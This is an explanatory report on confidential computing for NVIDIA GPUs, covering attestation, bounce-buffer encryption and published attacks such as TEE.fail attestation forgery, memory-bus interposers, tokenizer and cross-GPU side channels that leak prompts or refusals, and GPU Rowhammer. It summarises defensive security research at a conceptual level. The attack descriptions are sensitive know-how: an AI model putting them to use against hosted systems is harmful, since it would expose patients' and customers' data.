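1. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the scan with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key, and writes the ciphertext and its tag to the bounce buffer.
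2. A copy engine fetches them over PCIe, checks the tag and writes the decrypted scan to the protected region.
3. The GPU's cores run the network on the plaintext.
4. A copy engine encrypts the diagnosis and writes it to the bounce buffer, and the software in the virtual machine checks and decrypts it.

The company's weights and GPU programs travel to the GPU in the same way. The extra copying and encryption slow down jobs that move a lot of data, and a later section covers by how much.

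Existing software rarely needs changes to run in confidential mode, because the driver and the GPU's firmware do the encryption. The main exceptions are programs that use pinned memory, which is ordinary computer memory that the GPU normally reads and writes directly. NVIDIA's software can often substitute encrypted copying, which is slower, but some functions return an error instead.

Protecting commands is more complicated. The driver normally writes commands to memory that the GPU can read, puts a pointer to them in a queue, and signals the GPU to start. In confidential mode, the queues for sensitive work are inside the protected region, where the driver cannot write. The driver therefore needs something already running on the GPU to bring commands in, but nothing is running there at first.

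Gu and colleagues worked out how the part of the driver that manages shared virtual memory solves this problem. The driver first writes a set of fixed commands to unprotected memory and signs them, and SEC2 checks the signature before running them. The commands set up 16 launch channels inside the protected region. They contain no secrets, so the driver does not encrypt them.

Each launch channel then alternates between two steps. The first, which never changes, decrypts the next instructions and places them in the protected region. The second runs those instructions, which decrypt the driver's actual command and start it on another copy engine. A partner channel then moves the launch channel on to its next decryption step.

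When the job ends, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware wipes the GPU's state and memory before another customer can use it. The GPU also destroys the session keys. During the job, SEC2 wipes any memory that the driver frees, a chunk at a time. If the driver shuts down, the keys are lost, and the GPU will not establish new ones until a reset has cleared its memory. Customers must therefore run a background program that keeps the driver loaded between jobs.

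### Attesting the GPU

Before the hospital sends any scans, it needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware in the right mode. A program called a verifier collects and checks this evidence. NVIDIA supplies one verifier that runs inside the confidential virtual machine and another as an online service.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each H100. It issues a certificate for the matching public key.
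2. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to create a second key pair, the attestation key. It signs a certificate for this pair with the Device Identity Key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The certificates for the provisioner (the NVIDIA authority that signs each GPU's identity), for the GPU model and for NVIDIA's root authority come from the driver.
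4. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks that the signatures link the certificates to the root.
5. The verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
6. The verifier requests the attestation report and checks the GPU's signature on it. The report contains 64 measurements of things such as firmware and settings, and also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.
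7. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's lists of correct measurements for those two versions. It checks the signature on each list and compares the GPU's measurements with the allowed values.
8. If everything matches, the verifier or the user marks the GPU as ready. Until then, the driver accepts no work.

The 64 measurements sit in special hardware storage that software can add to but not overwrite. In designs of this kind, a new measurement *m* replaces the stored value *M* with a hash of the two together:

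M_new = H(M ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ denotes concatenation. If the GPU measured malicious firmware that ran early in start-up, later code could not remove the trace, because it would have to find an input that turns the altered hash back into the expected one.

NVIDIA's measurements cover selected registers that matter most for security and confirm that the GPU completed the steps for entering confidential mode. NVIDIA did not try to measure everything because the GPU has too many registers and too much memory, and the correct value for each would be hard to work out. The measurements can't rule out a problem in a part of the chip that NVIDIA chose not to measure.

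The hospital has to attest the confidential virtual machine as well as the GPU, because the local verifier that checks the GPU runs inside that virtual machine. Anyone who can forge the CPU's report can therefore fake both attestations, and researchers have since shown that this is a real danger. With the online service, the hospital doesn't have to trust a verifier inside the virtual machine, but the server needs a network connection. A local verifier works offline, but it might accept a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked.

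As with any TEE, the hospital has to trust the manufacturer. NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware, writes the lists of correct measurements and runs the service that reports revoked certificates.

### Why the GPU's memory is not encrypted

The scans and weights sit in the protected region as plaintext because, as in Graviton, the memory chips share a sealed package with the processor. NVIDIA considers the chips safe from everyday physical attack tools such as interposers, which an attacker places on a connection to watch its traffic. Leaving this memory unencrypted lets the GPU compute and read its memory at normal speed.

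An attacker could in principle open the package and probe the connections inside it. NVIDIA's threat model covers software attacks, basic physical attacks, and attempts to replay old data or restore old software, but it excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues agree that opening the package would be difficult, because modern GPUs have many dense layers of wiring and an attacker would probably destroy the chip. The exclusion seems reasonable if the attacker is a cloud administrator, who would also have to explain a missing or ruined GPU. It is less reassuring if the attacker is a government that has physical control of the server and can afford to destroy several chips.

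### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues also tested the protection from the position of an attacker who controls the host. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The system did not support several confidential GPUs at once, so they attached one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine. They ran two versions of the driver.

They first measured the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB range of control registers four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. The table shows the results.

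| Result | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall cut the number of readable values from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. An attacker can't tell whether a zero comes from a hidden register or an unused address. But NVIDIA does not publish what the 1,042 remaining registers do, so nobody outside the company can judge whether any are dangerous. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what they are for and why the host needs them. The scan tested only reading, and a register the host could change might be a bigger problem than one it could read.

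The driver encrypts each command it exchanges with the GSP but leaves the command's header in plaintext, along with a table listing where all the messages are in memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find it by checking the start of each 4-kilobyte page for a number equal to that page's address. The attacker can then use the table to find the message queues and read from the headers how many parts each message has. When a message has more than one part, that number is often enough to identify the type of command.

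The queues also contain unprotected pointers to the next message to read and the next to write. Gu and colleagues say an attacker could change them to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They did not demonstrate this attack, and a counter like the one that prevents replays on the copy engines would probably catch repeated or reordered messages. They recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well as the commands.

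In the third test, Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because sending the request took most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that watches the requests and replies could distinguish large transfers from small ones. Gu and colleagues suggest making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

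This leak is much smaller than the one Hunt and colleagues found in 2020, when they guessed a photograph's category from the running times of GPU programs. Gu and colleagues timed only transfers the driver makes to manage the GPU, and did not try to infer anything about a customer's data from the timings.

The last problem involves semaphores, small counters that the GPU updates to tell the driver that it has finished a task. While the copy engines encrypt their semaphores, SEC2 leaves its own unencrypted because it can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and none of the 44 keys protects messages from SEC2 to the CPU. The host can therefore read and change SEC2's semaphores.

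This matters most when SEC2 wipes memory. The driver signs its wiping commands without encrypting them, so the host can see when a wipe takes place but cannot alter the command. The host could, however, falsify the signal that the wipe has finished, and the driver might then reuse memory that still held old data. Gu and colleagues did not try this attack. Any old data would still be inside the protected region, so the host could not read it directly.

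SEC2's command queue is also exposed when the driver sets up the launch channels. A host could point the queue at its own commands, but SEC2 would reject them because they lack a valid signature. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this queue too. They were less concerned about a smaller leak, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU records a memory fault, because faults are rare.

These findings show that the host can watch the GPU's activity in some detail and perhaps disrupt it, but none of them gave the host access to a scan or to the network's weights. Disruption alone adds little, because the host can already switch the GPU off. A disruption that changed the network's answer without triggering an error would be much more serious, but the study does not show that this is possible.

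### What remains guesswork

The study's main gap is the route that patients' scans and the company's weights take. CUDA's closed-source driver handles this data. Gu and colleagues replaced the encryption library it calls with a modified copy, and saw the driver fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts what it sends, and it fits NVIDIA's description. But they could not see whether CUDA protects everything it should, and marked both the confidentiality and the integrity of this route as unknown. They label their account of how CUDA probably handles programs and their settings and data as speculation.

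Gu and colleagues also partly inferred which processor does what. A talk at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference described the FSP as switching on confidential mode and performing attestation, while NVIDIA's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. The NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread on start-up order wrote that part of the GSP signs the attestation messages. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for security, since NVIDIA's firmware controls all three processors and customers have to trust all of it. That is right for a customer deciding whether to trust the GPU, but an auditor looking for bugs would need to know which firmware to examine, and NVIDIA has released most of it only as compiled programs.

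Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published a response. Newer drivers have two dedicated keys for wiping memory, whereas older ones reused a key from another channel. One of the new keys was still unused when Gu and colleagues examined it, and they guess that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the wiping commands with it.

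## Physical and timing attacks on confidential GPUs (2025 to 2026)

Gu and colleagues attacked confidential mode through software and did not reach a scan. In October 2025, researchers published attacks on the server's main memory, where the confidential virtual machine keeps its data and keys. The GPU depends on that virtual machine, which checks the GPU's attestation report and encrypts everything it sends to the GPU.

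### Memory encryption that repeats itself

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt main memory deterministically, so a repeated write gives a repeated ciphertext. Intel uses AES-XTS, which encrypts each 16-byte block P as

C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where T is a number that the processor derives from the block's address and a second secret key. Because of T, the same data looks different at two different addresses. But T stays the same from one write to the next, whereas the IV in AES-GCM changes with every message.

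Suppose the hospital's program writes each diagnosis to the same 16 bytes of memory, and somebody records the traffic between the processor and the memory chips:

| Scan | The program writes | The observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no tumour | 4F A1 … |
| 2 | no tumour | 4F A1 … |
| 3 | tumour | 9C 07 … |
| 4 | no tumour | 4F A1 … |

The observer can't decrypt anything but can tell that the third patient's result differs from the others. An observer who can also submit a healthy person's scan will see 4F A1 again and learn what it means. From then on, the observer can read every diagnosis. This works only for data with few possible values, because the observer can't match ciphertexts to values that never repeat.

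AES-XTS has no replay protection either. An attacker who can change the memory traffic as well as read it could replace 9C 07 with the earlier ciphertext, 4F A1, and the processor would decrypt it to "no tumour" without reporting an error.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe this in *TEE.fail* as a step back from SGX on desktop processors, which had integrity and replay protection. Intel gave up both protections to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

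### WireTap and Battering RAM

An interposer for main memory is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Earlier estimates put the cost of equipment for an interposer attack at about $170,000, so the threat seemed limited to governments and well-funded laboratories.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University then built WireTap, a passive interposer that only records traffic. They made it from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. By matching ciphertexts to known values, much as the observer does in the tumour example, they extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports.

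Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active device that cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It initially passes memory traffic through unchanged. After the researchers flip a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations they control, which lets them corrupt encrypted data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). It works against both SGX and SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD had issued fixes for BadRAM, a related attack the same team published in 2024, but those fixes did not stop Battering RAM.

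Both attacks targeted servers with DDR4 memory. Intel's TDX runs on newer processors with faster DDR5 memory, so in early October 2025 it was still possible that such attacks would not work on the machines hosting confidential GPUs.

### TEE.fail

The WireTap team closed that gap on 28 October 2025. Chuang and colleagues recorded DDR5 traffic with equipment that again cost under $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected platforms as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a server's owner has.

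Their main target was a small Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which runs inside SGX. It holds a key that vouches for the keys that sign individual reports, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. The signature method, ECDSA, combines a hash of the message *h*, the private key *d*, a one-time secret *k* and a public number *r* into

s = (h + rd) / k

Anyone who learns *k* can solve for the private key:

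d = (sk − h) / r

For example, if h = 5, r = 7, d = 10 and k = 3, then s = 75/3 = 25, and (25×3 − 5)/7 = 10, which is d. (Real signatures do this arithmetic modulo a very large prime.) The signing code processes *k* a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select one entry from a small table. The selected entry passes through memory, where its ciphertext reveals which entry it was. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key from a single signature.

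The attack worked on a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, so a customer who refuses outdated machines would still have accepted it. With the stolen key, the attackers could sign a TDX or SGX report for any program on any computer, even if the program was running without protection.

After earlier attacks, AMD added a feature to its newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor. The feature does not protect against an attacker who taps the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a SEV-SNP virtual machine. This result is narrower than the one on Intel because the keys belonged to a program in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system.

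### A genuine report from another computer

In the systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked, the GPU's attestation report did not tie the GPU to a particular confidential virtual machine. Normally the CPU's report compensates by authenticating the verifier, and an honest verifier requests a report only from the GPU in its own server. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can replace the verifier with their own program, which could request a report from a GPU in another server.

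A dishonest host could then deceive the hospital as follows:

1. The host runs the tumour-finding network on an ordinary virtual machine and an ordinary GPU.
2. It forges a TDX report with the fingerprint that the hospital expects.
3. It obtains a GPU report from a real H100 in confidential mode in some other computer, and presents it as its own.
4. The hospital finds that both signatures are valid and sends its scans, which the host can read.

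Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of substitution on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. One application hosts programming notebooks, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without a TEE.

The attack worked because GPU attestation proves only that a protected GPU exists somewhere, and the customer relies on the CPU to prove that this GPU is doing the work. Nobody extracted a key from the NVIDIA GPU or read its protected region.

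Besides forging reports, an attacker might read the virtual machine's main memory. The virtual machine keeps the scans there before encrypting them for the GPU, along with the encryption keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from an enclave's memory on another system, the Secret blockchain network, without attacking attestation. They did not report trying this on the keys shared with a GPU, but those keys pass through the same kind of memory.

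### What the vendors promised

| Company | Position on memory interposers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Aims to ensure that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code" | Acknowledged TEE.fail |
| Intel | Offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers | No entry in the public list of vulnerabilities (CVE) for WireTap or Battering RAM; TEE.fail also out of scope |
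| AMD | Places physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's scope | No fix planned |

NVIDIA's statement comes from the August 2025 version of the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur. It holds for PCIe, where every message has a fresh IV, but not for DDR memory, which NVIDIA doesn't control. The same paper leaves the protection of the virtual machine's memory to the CPU vendors, who exclude this attack. Intel says it had described the limits of AES-XTS in a 2021 publication, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) refers to its original technical paper. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper would reasonably but wrongly conclude that someone had dealt with interposers.

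According to CyberInsider, the researchers notified the vendors between April and August 2025, and NVIDIA was among those that acknowledged the findings. NVIDIA could not have fixed the flaw, which lies in other companies' processors, but it could have changed the wording.

The CPU vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is defensible for a large cloud provider with guarded buildings, where an attacker would have to open a server and attach equipment unnoticed. It is much harder to defend when customers rely on the TEE because they do not trust the operator. Many blockchain projects let anyone, anywhere, join with a server that passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues also attacked one of these, BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars' worth of transactions a month, and showed that an operator could trade ahead of its users undetected.

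### Testing the proposed fixes

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that binds the GPU's report to the virtual machine by embedding the NVIDIA report in a field of the Intel report, so that one signature covers both. This stops a host from pairing an honest virtual machine's report with a GPU report from elsewhere. But the binding fails in the case that TEE.fail demonstrated, because an attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign an Intel report containing any GPU report.

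To bind in the other direction, the GPU would sign a statement naming the virtual machine it is connected to. The attacker would then need to connect a real confidential GPU to the fake virtual machine. This would make the attack more expensive, but the fake virtual machine would still receive the hospital's scans before the GPU did. To avoid trusting the CPU, the hospital would have to agree on keys directly with the GPU, as Hunt and colleagues proposed in Telekine.

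Another approach is to prove where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the Intel report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software a computer started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so a valid TPM report shows that the machine belongs to that provider. Both reports contain fingerprints of the same start-up software, and a verifier compares them to detect reports from two different machines. The prototype runs on Google Cloud with TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP can't support the scheme yet because it does not record software that loads after launch.

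This would catch a company that claims to use a reputable cloud but runs its servers in a garage. It does not protect against the cloud provider, which Rezabek and colleagues trust because it would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. That is probably true of the provider as a business, but it is less certain that the same reasoning would deter every technician with a key to the server room. The approach also requires customers to trust the cloud provider again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

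A list of approved processors is simpler than a location check. Intel suggests that platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects are adopting either lists or location checks. NVIDIA's GPU attestation also doesn't reveal where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. That paper proposes recognising individual GPUs by small differences in their memory timing, but its method is meant for customers of consumer cards without a TEE.

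The only fix for the underlying flaw is to encrypt memory differently on every write. Intel has indicated that it cannot add this to existing processors through an update, so it would require new chips, and Chuang and colleagues say it needs more research to work at the scale of a server's memory. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors offer an integrity mode that checks for altered data. Intel says this helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It can't help against TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without altering it.

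### Reading prompts from memory accesses

Some attacks need no equipment. The most serious one for language models targets the tokenizer, the program that splits a user's text into numbered pieces called tokens before the model processes it. The tokenizer runs on the CPU and looks up each piece of text in a table. Encryption hides the table's contents, but not which addresses the program reads.

To process the word "cat", a typical tokenizer looks up "c", "a" and "t", then the pairs "c+a" and "a+t". If it next looks up "c+at", it must have merged "a" with "t". An observer who knows where each entry sits in memory can therefore follow the merges and reconstruct the text.

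*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, TDXRay, that reconstructed prompts from an unmodified virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The attacker controls the hypervisor and watches which blocks of memory the virtual machine touches. To locate the table entries, the attacker first sends known prompts. The reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several families of models.

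This attack works against confidential virtual machines on real hardware. Turning on the GPU's confidential mode would not stop it, because the leak happens before the data reaches the GPU. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU hides its memory accesses from the host, but made the tokenizer 632 times slower in Lee and colleagues' tests.

The standard defence is oblivious RAM, which makes the sequence of addresses independent of the data. Lee and colleagues adapted a version in which the program shuffles a table of N entries in a secret order and adds √N dummy entries. The program copies each entry it reads into a small store, which it scans in full on every read. If it needs an entry again, it uses the copy and reads an unused dummy from the table. The host therefore sees every location read at most once and learns nothing from the order. After √N reads the dummies may run out, and the program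 has to reshuffle everything. A table of 250,000 entries would need a reshuffle every 500 reads.

Because a tokenizer's tables never change, Lee and colleagues can keep several copies, each in a different order, and serve requests from some while reshuffling others. They also split long prompts into chunks so that the GPU can start on one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next. In a TDX virtual machine with an H100, the delay before the first word of the answer matched that of an unprotected tokenizer for three of the four models they tested, at prompt lengths typical of real services. A more conventional oblivious RAM made users wait 3.1 times as long on average. The host can still see a prompt's length, although padding prompts to a few standard lengths would make this less exact.

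### Timing a neighbour's GPU

Cloud providers often rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, showed that one customer can learn about another's work even though each has a separate GPU. Both GPUs exchange data with the server's main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in main memory and times each read. The reads slow down when the other GPU writes to many different parts of memory.

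Song and colleagues used this to estimate the length of a language model's answers. When they could separate one request from the next, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means both rank the answers in the same order. The attack failed on about a third of attempts because they couldn't separate the requests.

They also tried to detect when the model had refused to answer, which reveals something about what the user asked. On one small model, their balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and answers equally, was 95.5%. On a larger one, two of three attempts gave 65% and 82%, and the third failed. The method did not work on Mistral-7B because the model rarely gave a short refusal.

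The victim must also send data to main memory steadily, for example because its model is too large for the GPU. A standard serving system, vLLM with the LMCache add-on, sent data in short bursts, and the attacker did no better than chance.

Song and colleagues did not run these attacks in confidential mode, but their results give some reason to expect a weaker signal there. Transfers through an ordinary bounce buffer produced no signal. The effect also grew with the number of different memory pages the victim touched, and a bounce buffer reuses the same pages. However, a confidential GPU's bounce buffer works differently from the one they tested, and TDISP, which lets the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly, might bring the leak back.

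A cloud provider could prevent the attack by placing customers on separate memory controllers, which cut the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. Alternatively, the victim can keep accessing a constant 256 MB of memory. This reduced the attacker to guessing, but it also reduces speed by an amount that Song and colleagues did not measure.

### Shared counters in Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's GH200 Grace Hopper module combines a CPU with a GPU of the same Hopper generation as the H100, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters track which pages the GPU reads most often, and the driver moves those pages into the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (*PAGE404*, 2026) found that customers share these counters even when NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the GPU into partitions.

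There are only about 360 to 380 counters. By reading enough pages, one customer can push out another customer's counters, and the pages that should have moved stay where they are. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could use this to exchange about 8,500 bits a second. The driver also leaks information, because it moves pages more slowly while it is busy with another customer's work. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to tell language models apart with roughly 90% accuracy and to estimate the length of a prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average.

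NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it did not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues correctly replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. However, their experiments ran customers in containers that shared one driver, without confidential mode. In the setups that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each confidential virtual machine has its own driver and one or more whole GPUs to itself, so a neighbour in another partition could not mount this attack. The shared counters would matter if providers began to divide confidential GPUs among customers.

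### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Attackers have used this effect, known as Rowhammer, on CPUs for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such flips on a GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. Testing four sections of its memory for 30 hours each produced only eight flips, but these were enough to damage the accuracy of machine-learning models.

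*GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips on the same card to change the GPU's page tables. An attacker can then corrupt the GPU driver's data on the CPU and take over the whole computer.

NVIDIA's recommended defence was error-correcting memory, which on these cards appears to store one extra byte for every 16. It can correct one wrong bit per group and detect two, but with three it may change the data to another wrong value. This seemed sufficient while attacks produced few bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number on the A6000 from about 16 per gigabyte in the first attack to about 114,000 by reading the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows, which draw the chip's built-in defence away from the target.

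Lin and colleagues caused so many bit flips that some landed together. Even with error correction on, this produced an error about once an hour that the A6000 could not repair, and each one made the GPU unusable until a reset. They also found that the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects such an error, which was long enough for a program to use the corrupted data and gain control of the system. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings private until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

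None of this work attacked a GPU in confidential mode. The cards that Lin and colleagues tested have no TEE and use GDDR6 memory, while the H100 uses stacked memory inside the chip's package. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100 with an earlier version of that stacked memory, although an attack thousands of times stronger has since appeared. The H100 also serves one virtual machine at a time, so an attacker would need to run code inside the victim's virtual machine, which could happen if the victim let outside users run programs there.

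The risk may be greater for NVIDIA's newer RTX PRO 6000, which supports confidential mode but uses GDDR7, a successor to the memory in the cards that failed. Its memory chips are mounted separately on the circuit board, so the argument that a sealed package protects the H100's memory from attackers doesn't apply.

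## Extending protection from one GPU to a rack (2025 to 2026)

The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its exposed memory chips, according to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for driver version 580. This should stop anyone who taps the circuit board from reading the data.

Data also leaves the GPU's package when a model is too large for one GPU. A language model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 GB at one byte per weight, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. To have such a model write reports on the hospital's scans, the company would need at least five H100s for the weights alone.

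A common way to divide the work is to give each GPU some of the columns of every weight matrix. In the earlier example, with x = (5, 6) and W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the first GPU holds the column (1, 3) and computes 23, and the second holds (2, 4) and computes 34. The next layer needs both numbers, so each GPU sends its result to the other over NVLink. Anyone who can read that link gets the output of every layer, which depends on the patient's scan. With enough inputs and outputs, an attacker could in principle also solve for the weights, the danger that led Sun and colleagues to blind the data between layers on phones.

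### Eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine

The first release of confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, so it could not run a model of this size at full speed. NVIDIA's stopgap for the Hopper generation is Protected PCIe, in which the host assigns eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them to a single confidential virtual machine. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still passes through an encrypted bounce buffer, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, which NVIDIA says is for speed.

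Because one virtual machine has all twelve chips, no other customer's GPU shares the links. The attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so a host that altered a switch's settings would risk discovery. A cloud administrator working remotely therefore has no obvious way to read the NVLink traffic. Someone who attached probes to the links could read it, although NVLink is much faster than the memory connections researchers have tapped so far.

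The mode works only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs, so a customer who needs two linked GPUs has to rent all eight. Programs can use only one communication library, NVIDIA's NCCL, and developers cannot use NVIDIA's profiling tools.

In August 2025, neither Protected PCIe nor the newer Blackwell GPUs had the automatic key replacement that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. NVIDIA acknowledged that on Protected PCIe an attacker with privileged access could collect ciphertext and try to break the key.

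### Blackwell encrypts the links

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt NVLink traffic too. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but the driver NVIDIA released that month allowed only one per virtual machine. NVIDIA called the limit temporary.

The software caught up over the following months. In March 2026 Corvex (2026), an AI cloud company, announced that it had a server of this kind in production, with encrypted NVLink and Intel TDX, but it published no measurements. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed two Blackwell server boards, the HGX B200 and B300, as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

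| Hardware | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, ordinary confidential mode | 1 | None |
| HGX H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | None |
| HGX B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |

Although a virtual machine can have up to eight GPUs, operators still cannot always choose a smaller number. A draft of NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* covers confidential containers, which are packaged programs that each run inside a small confidential virtual machine. It requires one virtual machine to receive every GPU in the server, so two customers could not take four GPUs each.

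### Letting the GPU into private memory

Blackwell also added support for a faster connection between the CPU and the GPU. A bounce buffer is necessary because the CPU blocks every device from a confidential virtual machine's private memory. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, developed two standards that let the CPU grant access to a device it has checked.

The first is Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). The PCIe hardware at each end of the link encrypts and authenticates every packet with AES-GCM, and uses counters to detect replayed or missing packets. Packet headers normally stay readable, so someone tapping the link could still learn the size and address of each transfer.

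The second is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which governs when a device may use the virtual machine's memory. Because the hypervisor is untrusted, a trusted component on the CPU, such as Intel's TDX module, carries out the CPU's side of the protocol. For the company's server, the protocol works roughly as follows.

1. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the virtual machine. The trusted component opens an SPDM session with the GPU and collects its certificates and firmware measurements.
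2. The two sides agree on IDE keys inside that session and load them into the PCIe hardware. The hypervisor carries the messages but cannot read them.
3. The trusted component asks the GPU to lock its interface. The GPU freezes the settings that the host could otherwise change, such as the addresses where its registers appear, and returns a fresh random number.
4. The GPU reports its locked settings. The virtual machine checks them, along with the certificates and measurements, and decides whether to accept the GPU.
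5. If it accepts, the trusted component sends a start command containing the random number from step 3. The GPU begins to run, and the CPU opens the virtual machine's private memory to it.

The random number prevents the host from changing the settings after the check. If the host unlocks the GPU, alters it and locks it again, the GPU issues a new number and rejects a start command with the old one. If the host changes a locked setting while the GPU is running, the GPU enters an error state and stops accepting protected traffic. The virtual machine then has to repeat the whole process.

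Once the GPU is running, it marks its requests as trusted. The CPU checks that the memory page belongs to the same virtual machine as the GPU before sending the data. The hospital's scan travels straight from private memory to the GPU, and the PCIe hardware encrypts it on the way. This removes the bounce buffer and the software encryption and extra copying it required.

TDISP does not protect against the attacks on main memory, because the scan is still stored there with the same deterministic encryption. It also does not prevent the substitution that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated, because a host with a stolen Intel signing key could forge the report of a virtual machine that had never run the protocol.

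### Who can use TDISP

The CPU, GPU, firmware and driver must all support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must pass the encrypted packets through. Blackwell GPUs can use TDISP, unlike Hopper GPUs, but one part of Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 paper still described it as a future option for the B100 and B200. Driver 580, from the same month, listed only bounce-buffer modes.

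Intel introduced its CPU-side version, TDX Connect, with the Xeon 6 line, and AMD introduced its version, SEV-TIO, with the Zen 5 generation. The AMD processors in NVIDIA's draft list for confidential containers, Milan and Genoa, both predate Zen 5, so a server using either would need a bounce buffer.

In 2026, deployments lagged behind what the hardware supported. In July, NVIDIA still named reduced bandwidth between the CPU and the GPU as one of the two main causes of slowdown in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid's August benchmark of Blackwell GPUs used bounce buffers. A customer renting a confidential Blackwell GPU at the end of 2026 will probably get bounce buffers too, unless the provider specifically offers TDISP.

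### The Vera Rubin rack

Eight GPUs are too few for the largest models. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which NVLink joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain that covers the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every bus in the rack.

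The rack uses NVIDIA's own Vera CPU and contains no Intel processor, so a stolen Intel key would be useless against it. But customers depend on NVIDIA for both the CPU and the GPUs, so a single leak of its signing keys could undermine the security of the whole system.

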